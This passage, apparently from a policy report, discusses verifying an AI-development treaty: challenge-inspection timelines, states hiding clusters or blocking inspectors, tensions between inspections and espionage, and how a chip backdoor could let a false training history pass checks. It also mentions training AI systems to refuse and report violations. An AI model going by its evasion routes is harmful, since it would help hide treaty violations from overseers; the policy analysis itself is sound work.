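Suppose the evidence becomes strong enough on day 100 of the run. The suspected state has five days to explain. If the treaty's executive council then takes four days to approve a challenge inspection, and the state takes the full 24 hours allowed to admit inspectors, they enter on day 110, when the run is about 38% complete. During those 24 hours, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it, so removing 310 racks of equipment unseen would be hard. If the evidence arrived on day 285 instead, the inspectors would come too late to stop the run, and someone could already have copied the finished model.

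On-chip mechanisms would not help, because these H100s don't have them. If the state had instead stolen new chips with 30-day licences, the chips would have stopped after about a tenth of the run.

Finding the chips might not prove a violation. The example agreement bans undeclared training runs, so the state could erase the drives and claim it had used the chips for weather forecasting. The agreement would be much easier to enforce if it also required states to declare every large cluster, because the hidden data centre would then itself be a violation.

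The state might also refuse to admit the inspectors, or use its veto in the council to block the inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right. The other state could then respond without proving what was in the building, but both states would have to give up their vetoes over inspections.

### How the routes can undermine each other

Information from inspections can aid espionage. Under the draft treaty, the American and Chinese governments would receive everything its technical body learned, unfiltered. This would help intelligence agencies combine inspection reports with their own sources, but it would also give the inspected state a reason to treat every inspector as a spy and limit what the inspectors see. A state might trust inspectors from a third country more, but Baker and colleagues warn that an international inspectorate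 would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence capabilities. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

Lists of declared sites carry the military risk described earlier, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union still told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

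Inspections can expose intelligence sources. Agencies often share information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on, so inspectors may be unable to explain why they chose a building. The suspected state could still guess that someone had informed on it. Also inspecting some randomly chosen buildings would make this harder to guess, but would use up part of the yearly allowance of inspections.

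Aggressive intelligence work could make inspectors lose their access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit researchers for a secret project to see who accepts. A government could do this to its own citizens, but if a rival's agents did it, the host government would probably regard it as espionage and might expel the inspectors.

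Technical methods can interfere with each other too. Some on-chip designs encrypt the data that chips exchange, which protects it from thieves but makes a network tap useless unless the inspectors have the keys. The two states would have to decide who holds the keys before they ordered the chips or the taps.

Relying on one supplier could defeat several checks at once. If the inspectors' trusted cluster used the same type of chip as the data centre, a backdoor in that chip could make a false training history pass the test. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner convert its code to run on the verifier's own hardware, so that inspectors can compare the results. Using different suppliers for chips, taps and meters, and different methods of signing their records, would also help.

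AI could weaken all three layers that rely on people. As AI systems take over more engineering work, a secret project will need fewer staff, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers, interview subjects and spies. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training the AI systems that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.
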